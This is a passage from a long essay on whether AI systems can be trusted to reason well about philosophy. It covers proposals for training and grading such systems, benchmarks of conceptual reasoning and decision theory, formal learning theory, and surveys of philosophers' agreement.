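Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan is arguably one from Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-run effects of advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. The AIs could differ in how heavily they rely on intuitions, how they weigh simplicity against fit to the data, and whether they trust intuitions about particular cases more than intuitions about general principles. Researchers would test the AIs on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then ask the best performers about philosophy.

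The plan is to learn from feedback where it exists and apply the lesson where it doesn't. People already do this on a small scale. Bentham's Bulldog cited the belief that stars still exist after they move out of sight as an example of knowledge that nobody can directly verify. A commenter on Forethought's site replied that people know this from physics, not reflection, and thought the same was true of ethics. Physicists have a well-tested account of why there is a limit to how far we can see, and it gives no reason to think that the place where the limit falls is special. But nobody has a tested theory that implies that insects matter morally.

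Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right way to reason about checkable questions might be the wrong way to reason about others. For example, succeeding in science may mostly require simple theories that fit the data, while succeeding in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training will also give superintelligent AIs better intuitions, free of common human biases such as ignoring the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. Combining the views of several of the best AIs might remove some remaining errors.

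The plan also has trouble choosing between AIs with equal scores. Suppose two AIs forecast elections and prove theorems equally well. One treats the intuition that pain is bad wherever it occurs as evidence, and the other ignores any intuition that does not follow from a simple general principle. Neither task requires this intuition, so their scores cannot show which AI treats it correctly. Yet the two may disagree completely about whether pain in insects is bad. The more constitutions the developers try, the more such ties they should expect among the top scorers, and the tied AIs will differ in ways the checkable questions did not test.

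In the comments, one reader argued that developers should not simply extrapolate from the checkable questions. If philosophy differs from science in a relevant way, they should reason carefully about how to adjust for the difference. Another suggested adding philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. The first reader thought this would help but not be enough, since people can also ask whether the norms an AI follows are plausible in themselves. Calling the plausible norms "right answers" too would only avoid the question of how people should decide what counts as right. This is a serious problem for the plan as an alternative to metaphilosophy, because the developers would need some metaphilosophy to fix it.

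There is some evidence on whether skill at technical work transfers to philosophy, and it is mixed. In 2023, when someone suggested to Dai that intelligence and careful thinking might explain success at both, he answered that cryptographers have to be highly intelligent and careful, yet as far as he could tell most of them are not particularly good philosophers. He guessed that good philosophical intuitions are also necessary, but had little idea how to break that down further. His view of cryptographers is only an impression, and many of them may never have tried philosophy.

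Language models seem to get better at conceptual reasoning as they get better at other things. Cooper and colleagues found that scores on their index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but in August 2026 each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. Cooper and colleagues also say that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify, because training depends on reliable feedback. They cite a 2026 report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify.

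If the index measures what it is meant to, these results are evidence against assuming that whichever AI is best at checkable work is also best at philosophy. They don't refute Shulman's plan, because he would compare ways of reasoning that developers had deliberately made different, and nobody has run that comparison. Researchers could run a small version now by instructing one model to reason in twenty different ways, ranking those ways by their performance on forecasting questions, and checking whether their scores on the index give the same ranking. If the rankings differed, the current argument for Shulman's plan would not be enough to support it.

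### Philosophers who grade AIs that grade AIs

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AIs, developers use the grades to improve them, and the improved AIs grade the next generation. Graders should judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion can be a sign of bad reasoning. Since humans do the first round of grading, the plan can work only if people can recognise philosophy that is better than their own.

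The author thinks people can usually recognise good philosophy, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, did excellent work than to do work of that quality. A reader on Forethought's site said this was "not at all obvious". Dai would presumably agree with the reader, since he thinks humans often fail to recognise good philosophy. Parfit is also an awkward example. We know he was a great philosopher partly because generations of philosophers studied and criticised his books, and a grader reading a new essay has no such help.

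When Fin Moorhouse interviewed the author for Forethought, he doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the ladder requires. They also discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own level. In the essay, the author accepts that graders might eventually reach a level at which they can no longer recognise work better than they could produce, but would find it a bit surprising if the pattern stopped abruptly.

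The ladder may fail without stopping abruptly. Suppose a grader scores an essay by the quality of its reasoning plus a bonus for polish, and the two vary independently and by the same amount across essays. When an essay scores 10 points above average, on average 5 of those points come from reasoning and 5 from polish. If developers train the next AI on the highest-scoring essays, it will probably learn to favor both equally. It will then give the same bonus when it becomes the grader, and later graders will have no reason to correct it. Scores would rise with each generation, and because part of the improvement would be real, it would be harder to notice that the rest came from polish.

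Cooper and colleagues have tried out the lowest rungs. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes their second test, LMCA, which consists of 560 short texts that take a position on topics such as decision theory and the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument using a detailed rubric. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists seven ratings, including how central an argument is to the position it attacks, how strong and correct it is, and how good it is overall. People can often judge an argument even if they disagree about the conclusion, so rating arguments avoids much of the difficulty of not knowing the answer.

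A model's score on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. It would be 100 if the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly and about 0 if they were unrelated. Overrating every argument by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, so the score measures how well a model tells better arguments from worse ones, not how accurately it rates each one.

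Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score about 85 out of 100, because the experts' ratings contain noise. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments and discussed them for seven or eight hours in total, and the estimate is based on how well the experts agreed. Under a simple model in which each rating is an argument's real quality plus random error, a score of 85 means that about 72% of the variation in the ratings (0.85²) comes from real differences in quality.

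That calculation treats a mistake as noise only if the experts do not share it. If they all overrated clever arguments about decision theory, their ratings would still agree, and a model would have to overrate those arguments too to get the highest possible score. The risk is considerable because Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and only some have a second rating. For the same reason, LMCA could not show that a model was better than the experts. A model whose ratings reflected flaws that all the experts had missed would lose points.

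In a further experiment, one model writes a new argument against a position and another rates it, using the rubric and the existing arguments with their human ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate. This is encouraging for the ladder, but people supplied the rubric and the examples, which keep the grader close to human standards. On a higher rung, the examples would come from other machines. A stronger experiment would remove the human examples, let several generations of models grade each other, and then have experts rate a sample of the final arguments without knowing their source. If the models' scores had gone up but the experts' ratings had not, the ladder would have failed.

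Researchers can also run an easier check before trusting a model as a grader. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes asking a model to produce something that meets a criterion and then asking it, in a separate request, whether the result meets that criterion. For example, a researcher could ask for an argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through, and then ask whether the argument does so. If the model often says no, it is not applying the same concept when it grades as when it writes. If it says yes, it may still have made the same mistake in both requests.

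### Settled questions about disputed problems

Philosophers who disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem still agree about what the competing theories recommend. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen, and causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best results. If the predictor is right with probability p, someone who takes only the opaque box can expect $1,000,000 × p, and someone who takes both can expect $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000. These are equal when p is 0.5005. So for a predictor who is right 50.02% of the time, evidential theory recommends taking both boxes, just as causal theory always does. Someone who rejects evidential theory can still work this out, and anyone who gets it wrong does not understand the theory.

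DTBench, the third test in the index, uses questions with answers of this kind. According to Epoch AI, it contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do. Of these questions, 407 have an objectively correct answer. The other 130 show which decision theory a model's answers fit and do not count towards its score. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked every answer.

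In early work of this kind, from December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers were more likely to take only the opaque box. Models with higher general ability were also more likely to do so, as measured by MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects, and by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* summarises these findings and updates them with models from early 2026.

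Since then, models have come to answer nearly all the questions with known answers correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, and Fable 5 scores 98%. Cooper and colleagues believe a perfect or nearly perfect score is possible, which leaves almost no room to distinguish better models. On the whole index, Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, against an estimated maximum of about 91. Most of the gap is in judging arguments and in consistency.

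The DTBench result matters for the complaint about feedback because the benchmark measures a real skill using hundreds of smaller questions on which experts agree, even though they dispute the main question of which decision theory to follow. A model that failed it should not advise anyone on decision theory. Fable 5's score of 98% shows that it can work out what a theory implies, but someone can do that perfectly for two theories without knowing which to follow.

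Models that are better at decision theory favour the opaque box more, but this correlation from 2024 is only weak evidence that Dai is correct. Human philosophers also know a lot about decision theory, and taking both boxes is popular among them, so competence in humans seems to go with the opposite choice. Better models may also have memorised more text from sites where taking one box is popular. The correlation would be better evidence if it appeared in models that were not trained on those sites.

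We can learn more by checking whether a model gives the same answer for the same reason in different problems. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, you each get $2 if you both cooperate and $1 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns you an extra dollar whatever your copy does, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem earns you an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor did. But your copy will almost certainly choose as you do, so cooperating is evidence that you will get $2 rather than $1. Anyone who takes only the opaque box because that choice is evidence of what is in it has the same reason to cooperate here.

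*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions pilot results in which cooperating with a copy was less popular among the models than taking one box, and raises the question of whether their reasoning about such problems is deep or shallow. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that models take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem but choose to smoke when a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Causal decision theory recommends smoking and taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory in its simplest form recommends the opposite in both cases, so the models' answers fit neither. They do fit functional decision theory, which recommends choosing as though your decision settled what every copy and accurate prediction of you does, but none of the models in the 2025 essay mentioned that theory. The models may instead be repeating the popular answer to each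 famous problem.

Unfamiliar problems can help distinguish these explanations. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, tested 15 leading models on 64 problems with varied stories, payoffs and probabilities. Each model answered each problem six times, giving 5,760 responses. On average, the models supported the evidential choice 84% of the time. We would not expect so strong a preference across new problems if the models were only reciting the answer to Newcomb's original problem, so they have learned something more general. It might still be a general habit of imitating one side of the debate.

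### Passing for Daniel Dennett

Dai has argued that a machine could imitate philosophers without learning what makes their reasoning good. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested how good an imitation could be. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and kept the model's first four answers to each without selecting the best ones. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, the questions included whether human beings have free will and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain. 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of each set of five.

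The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing and the 80% that Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. This was a strong result for a model that is now several generations old.

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of research on language models, takes such findings to show that models can "convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning", at least for non-specialist readers. But the participants saw only the reasoning in a short answer and could not ask the model to defend it. A student who had memorised Dennett's books could answer the same questions convincingly and still be unable to respond to a new objection. Vice also notes that the experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions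 a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

Even an excellent philosopher could fail the test, because it measures resemblance to Dennett rather than quality. Kant would have failed, and so would the model if it had presented a decisive objection to one of Dennett's views, since the experts would have identified the machine immediately. Since a skilful mimic could also pass, the result is very weak evidence about philosophical competence either way.

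Eric Schwitzgebel, who led the study, claims that human experts still think differently and better than language models, though he does not call for a blanket rejection of using models in philosophical writing. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* discussed his claim in July 2026. One commenter thought both parts of it were open to challenge, since human brains may also work by unconsciously predicting what comes next. But two thinkers could both work by prediction and still differ greatly in how well they reason, so this objection does not answer the claim that experts think better. Settling that would require a test of quality.

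### A test with planted mistakes

Researchers could create an answer key by planting mistakes in arguments. Suppose a philosopher writes two arguments that insects can suffer. One starts from how insects treat their injuries and argues that suffering is the best explanation. The other is: "Insects are sensitive to damage. Sensitive creatures can suffer. So insects can suffer." In the first sentence, "sensitive" means only that damage changes what insects do, and in the second it means having feelings. People can agree that this argument fails whether or not they think insects suffer.

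A test might contain 1,000 such pairs, with 200 for each of five kinds of mistake. Philosophers from opposing camps would write them together and confirm every planted mistake before giving the test to any machine. Half the pairs would support conclusions that one camp favours and half the opposite conclusions, so a machine could not do well just by favouring one camp's conclusions. A language model would then rewrite each broken argument to make it as persuasive as possible without removing the mistake. The researchers would keep only the pairs in which most ordinary readers preferred the broken argument. The machine being tested would have to identify the broken argument in each pair and locate the mistake.

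To address Dai's worry about undiscovered classes of problems, developers would train the machine to find four of the kinds of mistake and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each kind had been left out once. They would have to publish a pass mark beforehand. For example, the machine might have to keep at least half of its advantage over guessing when tested on mistakes of the kind left out. If it picks out 90% of the broken arguments of familiar kinds, where guessing would get 50%, it would need at least 70% on the kind left out. With 200 pairs of each kind, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, small enough to tell 70% from 50%.

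The main practical difficulty is that a large language model's training data already covers every kind of mistake in the textbooks, so leaving one kind out of the final training would not make it new to the model. Researchers could use a smaller model trained on filtered text, or look for mistakes that philosophers first described after the model's training data ended. Either approach would make the test harder to run, and there may not be many new kinds of mistake to find.

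Leahy could accept this test because it provides real feedback. The machine is either right or wrong about where the mistake is, and its developers can't explain away a bad score. Dai also has a reason to accept it, because he wants above all to be able to tell good arguments from persuasive ones, and the test requires a machine to do that. He could fairly object that finding mistakes is only part of evaluating arguments, and that a machine might find every planted mistake without ever having an idea of its own. That limits what a pass would show, but a failure would be easier to interpret. If a machine could find only the kinds of mistake it had been trained to find, nobody should rely on it to judge arguments about questions so new that people don't yet know what mistakes to look for.

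## Whether philosophical inquiry converges on one answer

Philosophers from opposing camps could agree on where a planted mistake is, so a test built from such mistakes has right answers. But Leahy suspects that there is no correct way to do the rest of philosophy. If he is right, a theory of good philosophical reasoning would have no single method to describe. If there is a correct method, we might expect people who follow it for long enough to reach the same answers, yet philosophers still disagree on most large questions after about 2,500 years. How strongly this counts against a correct method depends on whether a slow but reliable one would also leave people disagreeing for that long.

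### A machine that may always change its answer

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compared philosophy to the "General Turing Machine" of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine solves a problem by writing down the answer and stopping. Schmidhuber's machine can edit what it has written, and it never has to stop. It solves a problem if it makes finitely many edits and the last one leaves the right answer, but someone watching it cannot tell whether it has made its last edit.

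Dai asks what you would do if such a machine were your only way to solve some very important problems. You would try to find out how it works and make copies, and if you couldn't, you would put layers of protection around it. For philosophy, the machine is human discussion, and one way to protect it would be to halt technological progress through global coordination. This advice assumes that the discussion will eventually settle on the right answers if left undisturbed.

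The idea behind the comparison is older than Schmidhuber's machine. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked which questions a computer can answer if it may change its answer any finite number of times and doesn't have to signal that its answer is final. We now call such questions *computable in the limit*. E. Mark Gold published a closely related account in the same journal issue.

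The halting problem is the standard example. Although no procedure can solve it for every program, a computer can make a series of guesses about whether a given program will ever stop. It runs the program one step at a time, guesses "never stops" for as long as the program is running, and switches to "stops" if the program stops. If we write 0 for "never stops" and 1 for "stops", the guess about program p after t steps is

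f(p, t) = 1 if p has stopped within t steps, and 0 otherwise

For a program that runs forever, the guesses are 0, 0, 0 and so on. For one that stops after three steps, they are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. In both cases the guesses are right from some point onwards, and the guess changes at most once.

The guess "stops" is certain as soon as the computer makes it, but "never stops" remains provisional, since a program that has run for a billion steps might stop at the next one. Putnam wrote that if we always trust the latest answer, we will make a finite number of mistakes, but we are "never sure that we have the correct answer".

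Inquiry can converge on the right answer to at least one kind of question about philosophical arguments, namely whether a set of axioms is consistent. Someone can treat the axioms as consistent until somebody derives a contradiction, so she changes her mind at most once. Anyone who did this with Gödel's axioms about God had to change her mind when the theorem prover LEO-II found a contradiction, and will never have to change it back.

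### A limit on changes of mind

Putnam pointed out that it is better still to know a fixed limit on how many times a procedure will change its answer. For the halting problem, the limit is one. For the question "Does program A stop while program B runs forever?", it is two. The computer starts with "no", switches to "yes" if A stops while B is still running, and switches back if B stops later. After that second change, we know the answer is final.

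Putnam proved that the questions with a fixed limit on changes of answer are exactly those you can build from questions like the halting problem with a fixed pattern of "and", "or" and "not". Some other questions are computable in the limit but have no fixed maximum number of changes. One example is whether an odd number of the programs in a list will eventually stop. You can begin with "no" and change your answer each time a program stops. A list of ten programs allows at most ten changes, but lists can be any length, so no fixed number is enough for all of them.

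Even this method cannot settle some exact questions, such as whether a program will stop no matter which number you give it as input. You could try the inputs in order, guessing "no" whenever the program seems stuck on one and "yes" whenever it then stops. But if the program seems stuck for a while on every input and always stops eventually, you would keep switching forever. Putnam's results imply that every other strategy also fails for some program. Each program still either stops on every input or doesn't, so an inquiry can fail to settle even though there is a right answer. A lack of convergence in philosophy therefore would not prove that there is no right answer.

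Kevin Kelly and other philosophers have applied these ideas to science, in a field called formal learning theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* introduces it with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all are black. If she says "yes" until she sees a raven of another colour, she will change her mind at most once. She can never be certain that all ravens are black, but we can prove that her method reaches the truth, provided she would eventually come across a non-black raven if there were one.

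We can also compare methods without knowing the answer, by counting how many times each could lead us to change our minds. *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte 2005) applies the theory to Goodman's riddle about "grue" emeralds, which caused trouble for Carnap's rule. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or the ones we examine are green up to some point and blue from then on. Someone who says "all green" until she sees a blue one, and then says that the change came there, changes her mind at most once.

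Suppose someone else sees ten green emeralds and predicts that the blue ones will begin with the 21st. If the 21st is green, he has to give up his prediction. If he keeps seeing green ones, he must eventually say "all green", or he will stay wrong forever if all emeralds are green. If the 50th is then blue, he has to change his mind again. His method can therefore require at least two changes, while hers requires at most one. Someone who grew up speaking of "grue" and "bleen" would count the same number of changes, so the comparison does not depend on which words we start with.

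The theory gives a reason to prefer one method of prediction to another, which Carnap's rule did not, but only after someone has listed the possible answers, and the preference depends on which ones we take seriously. If the only options were "all green" and "blue from the 21st", both methods would need at most one change, so the theory would not favor either.

Kelly and his colleague Clark Glymour also asked what it would mean for inquiry to succeed on many questions together. *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* describes one version of scientific realism as the view that inquiry eventually answers "each clear question". Kelly and Glymour distinguished reaching the whole truth at one time from settling each question at its own time. If inquiry does only the second, there may never be a time when every question is settled. Even with an excellent method, philosophers could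 always have some questions left to settle.

### How philosophy differs from the machine

A result of this kind for philosophy would be valuable. If someone proved that a method for judging a certain class of arguments never needs to revise its verdict more than three times, people would know something about the method's reliability without knowing any of the answers. However, such proofs rely on conditions that most philosophical inquiry does not meet.

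A philosopher can withdraw a refutation, so a refutation is not permanent in the way a program's halting is. The student from the first section lost confidence in the case for taking only the opaque box and later regained it. She could change her mind again next year, so her two changes do not bring her any closer to a limit.

Philosophers also cannot list the possible answers in advance. When Nozick published Newcomb's problem, nobody had yet thought of functional decision theory, which is now one of the possible answers. Their questions change too. Putnam's machine keeps the question it is given at the start, while someone who starts by asking whether lying is always wrong may end up asking whether a misleading true statement counts as a lie.

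The most serious difference between the machine and the reasoner in Dai's three-part model is that her standards for a good argument change as she goes along. Whether a program stops does not depend on how anyone investigates it, and that fact makes the machine's last guess right or wrong. The comparison still works if some fact independent of the reasoner's standards makes her final answer correct. If there is no such fact, she may stop changing her mind, but it makes no sense to say that she has stopped at the right answer. Dai's comparison therefore assumes that such a fact exists, which Leahy doubts.

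We also can't use the comparison to predict how much agreement we should see by now. A machine that will settle on an answer tomorrow can have exactly the same history up to today as one that never will. To learn anything from the record of philosophy, we have to make further assumptions about how fast a good method should work.

### What philosophers believed in 2009 and 2020

The best evidence about agreement among philosophers comes from two surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing. In 2009 they invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 931 responded. In 2020 they invited 7,685 from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 responded. The table shows how many respondents accepted or leaned towards one answer to each of seven questions.

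| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes | 82% | 80% |
| Does God exist? | No | 73% | 67% |
| Could we have free will if earlier causes determined everything we do? | Yes, and we do have it | 59% | 59% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 56% | 52% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes | 56% | 62% |
| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | Yes | 39% | 38% |
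| What should you do in Newcomb's problem? | Take both boxes | 31% | 39% |

None of these questions came close to being settled in those eleven years. The differences between the surveys are small and may partly reflect who took part, or that people could endorse more than one answer in 2020. The rise in support for taking both boxes is misleading because support for taking only the opaque box also rose, from 21% to 31%. Among respondents who chose one side, the share who would take both boxes fell slightly, from about 60% to 56%.

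In 2015 Chalmers used the first survey to argue that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions, at least not to the extent that natural scientists have on theirs. If philosophers had converged on the truth on a large scale, most of them would now agree, and on most of these questions they don't. He did not deny that philosophers make progress in other ways. They understand the options better than their predecessors did, and they have agreed on some smaller results, such as that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge.

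Chalmers thought that philosophers keep disagreeing partly because of how their arguments work. A mathematician can start from premises that everyone accepts and prove something surprising. When a philosopher argues for a surprising conclusion, opponents can usually find a premise they are willing to reject. They then have to explain why they reject it, which makes the debate more sophisticated but doesn't end it.

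Daniel Stoljar defended a more optimistic view in a 2017 book. He thinks people overlook progress because they confuse topics with questions. The relation between mind and body is a topic that philosophers have disagreed about in every century, but the questions they disagree about have changed. In the seventeenth century, many asked whether the mind could arise from bits of matter that act on each other only by contact. Nobody asks this now, because physicists discovered that matter does not work that way. People now ask whether today's physics can explain conscious experience. Stoljar thinks philosophers have solved many past problems and that new ones have taken their place.

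If he is right, surveys of current opinion will make philosophy look worse than it is, because they cover the questions philosophers are debating today and leave out those they have finished with. Similarly, nearly all the patients in a hospital are ill, even if the doctors cure most of the people they treat, because patients go home when they recover.

Chalmers could answer that the question of whether the mind is physical means roughly the same thing today as it did to Descartes. Whether the old question has been answered or only reworded depends on how finely we distinguish questions, and each side can choose the distinctions that suit it. Physicists also get much of the credit in the seventeenth-century example, which supports Leahy's view that people need contact with the world.

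Historians could find out who is closer to the truth. They could collect a hundred questions from philosophy journals of the 1920s, in their original wording, without knowing which have since been answered. Philosophers from opposing camps would then say separately whether each question has an answer and what it is. If they gave the same answer to 70 questions, Stoljar's optimism would look justified, but if they agreed on only ten, it would be hard to maintain that old problems usually get solved.

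Williamson's optimism does not depend on convergence. In *Must Do Better*, an online discussion of one of Williamson's essays, Banno (2025) quotes him as writing that fundamental disagreement is conspicuous in most areas of philosophy, but that the best theories of 2004 were in most cases far better developed than those of 1964. His clearest examples are the logic of possibility and necessity and the theory of truth. But two rival theories can both become more precise and explain more without bringing people any closer to knowing which is true. This is real progress, but someone who needs to know whether to trust an AI's verdict on insects still wouldn't know.

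### What disagreement can show about method

Disagreement limits how reliable philosophers can be. If one choice in Newcomb's problem is correct, then at most 60% of the philosophers who chose a side in 2009 were right, and perhaps only 40%. A philosopher's opinion about the problem is therefore not much better than a coin toss, and may be worse, whatever methods they used.

People can disagree even when there is a correct method, because some of them may fail to apply it. In the Monty Hall problem, you choose one of three doors, one of which has a prize behind it. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that does not have it. You can then switch to the remaining door. When a magazine columnist wrote in 1990 that you should switch, thousands of readers, including many with doctorates, told her that she was wrong. But switching wins whenever your first choice was wrong,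 which happens two times in three. Her readers could have checked this by playing the game a hundred times and counting the wins, whereas repeating Newcomb's game would not settle the disagreement about it, because both sides already agree about who leaves richer.

Philosophers may also disagree for reasons unrelated to method. Dai wrote in the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that the writers he had read on decision theory and related subjects didn't seem to be trying very hard to find holes in their own ideas. A former philosophy graduate student replied that applicants for academic jobs have an incentive to seem dogmatic, and passed on a professor's cynical advice to leave any interesting flaw in your own theory out of the paper. By the professor's reasoning, a reviewer who noticed the flaw would want the paper published so that they could publish an easy reply, which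 would earn you a citation. If many philosophers followed this advice, the literature would contain more disagreement than their reasoning justified.

Some disagreements may not be real. Another commenter in that discussion suggested that the two sides of Newcomb's problem might be answering different questions. Taking both boxes may be the most useful decision for someone already in the situation, while taking one may be what the most useful general decision procedure would recommend. The commenter thought that most people can feel drawn to both answers, and that hidden ambiguities in the problem cause the conflict. This would explain why neither side can refute the other. But a person facing the boxes still has to choose, and deciding which of the two questions should guide that choice is just as hard as the original problem.

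Agreement is difficult to interpret too. Only 15% of respondents in 2009 accepted or leaned towards the existence of God, but among the 47 who specialised in the philosophy of religion, the figure was 72%. This is probably because people who already believe in God are more inclined to specialise in the subject, though perhaps the specialists know the arguments better. The 31 specialists in decision theory favoured taking both boxes by 19 to 8, a larger majority than in the profession as a whole. This counts somewhat against Dai's view that the popularity of this choice is a sign of bad reasoning, but the group was small, and its members' opinions may have been connected with their choice of field or teachers. Agreement among AI models trained on the same text is difficult to interpret for a similar reason.

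The pattern of disagreement is more informative than the amount. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers who believe in God were also more likely to deny that the mind is physical and to think that free will requires undetermined choices. A few basic commitments may therefore account for many of the disputes. If so, philosophers could be using much the same method and reaching different conclusions because they start with different commitments.

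Researchers could test whether philosophers share a method by asking them for their starting judgements about a new problem, giving them all the same arguments, and asking for their conclusions a few months later. If those who started with the same judgements mostly reached the same conclusions, that would be evidence of a shared method. If they disagreed as much as those who started with different judgements, there would be little reason to believe they shared one.

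### Theories that allow more than one standard

If philosophers share a method but have different starting points, and nothing makes one starting point correct, a theory could still describe where each starting point leads. It would take a person's initial judgements and standards as input and produce the conclusions she should draw. Geometry has worked like this since the nineteenth century. If you assume that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it, the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, whereas if you assume that there are many parallels, the angles add up to less. Geometers can prove what follows from each assumption without choosing between them.

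An AI with such a theory could tell a farmer that she should conclude that insects matter morally, given her judgements about pigs and fish and the weight she puts on simple principles. It could add that she would reach the opposite conclusion if she gave simplicity less weight. It could also report which conclusions hold for every standard that anyone seriously defends.

We would learn little from a theory that permits too many starting points. In the simulations of reflective equilibrium, for example, every claim belonged to some fully coherent position, and so did its denial. To be useful, the theory would need to exclude some standards for reasons their defenders could accept. It would also need to protect people from having their starting points changed for them. If an AI can persuade the farmer to care less about simplicity, it can lead her to either conclusion without making a mistake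 in reasoning.

Another kind of theory would improve its own standards in stages, like the compilers in the first section. Such a theory is circular because it uses philosophy to judge philosophy. The commenter who made the comparison with compilers thought that only some circles of this kind are harmless. The commenter also thought that most of our norms come from outside philosophy. For example, if lying is wrong in general, it is also wrong to lie about philosophy.

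A numerical example shows why those outside sources matter. Suppose we give a theory of norms 40 points of trust for its success in ordinary life, plus half of whatever trust we have in a theory of reasoning, and we score the theory of reasoning in the same way. If both scores start at 0 and we keep recalculating, they rise to 40, 60, 70 and 75, and approach 80. If they start at 100, they fall towards 80. The circularity is harmless here because every starting point leads to the same result. But if each theory's score were simply our trust in the other, with nothing added from outside, two theories that started at 30 would stay at 30 and two that started at 90 would stay at 90, so the final scores would only repeat our initial opinion.

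The same commenter compared the circle to a group of people who support whoever they find helpful. Nobody in the group has to define helpfulness for everyone else, but if they bargained, they might arrive at a common measure of it. The commenter offered this as speculation and admitted to finding it confusing. Bargaining would also give more influence to people who had more to offer, which is not obviously a good way to choose standards of reasoning.

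Philosophers could start from several very different sets of standards and see whether improving each set leads to the same result. If the revised standards came to agree, an error in any single starting point would be unlikely to explain the agreement. Programmers use a similar method to check whether an old compiler has passed a hidden fault on to its successor. They compile the new compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source code again, and compare the output with the version they already had. If all the tools work properly, the two should be identical. The philosophers' check would be weaker because they would be revising everything, whereas programmers hold the source code fixed.

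### What would decide between one standard and several

Running such a process could provide evidence but never certainty. Two sets of standards that still disagreed after a hundred rounds might agree after a thousand. Even permanent agreement could come from a bias shared by all the starting points.

A proof could do more to show whether philosophical inquiry converges. Tarski's condition determined which sentences count as true, while Carnap's conditions allowed conflicting rules. If researchers persuaded opposing camps to accept a list of conditions on good philosophical reasoning, they could try to prove that every standard meeting those conditions gives the same verdict on some question. They could also try to construct two such standards that give different verdicts on whether insects matter morally.

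Such a proof would be only as convincing as its conditions. If two standards met them, someone who disliked that result could propose another condition that excludes one of the standards, but would have to persuade the people who reason by that standard to accept it. If only one standard met them, a critic could argue that the conditions had already assumed one side's view.

Whether inquiry converges may also depend on the question. Nearly every serious standard rejects an argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through, and perhaps every reasonable standard must. But standards may always differ on how to weigh an insect's pain against a person's convenience. Leahy's doubt would then be justified for some philosophical questions and mistaken for others, and a theory could be useful by showing which are which.
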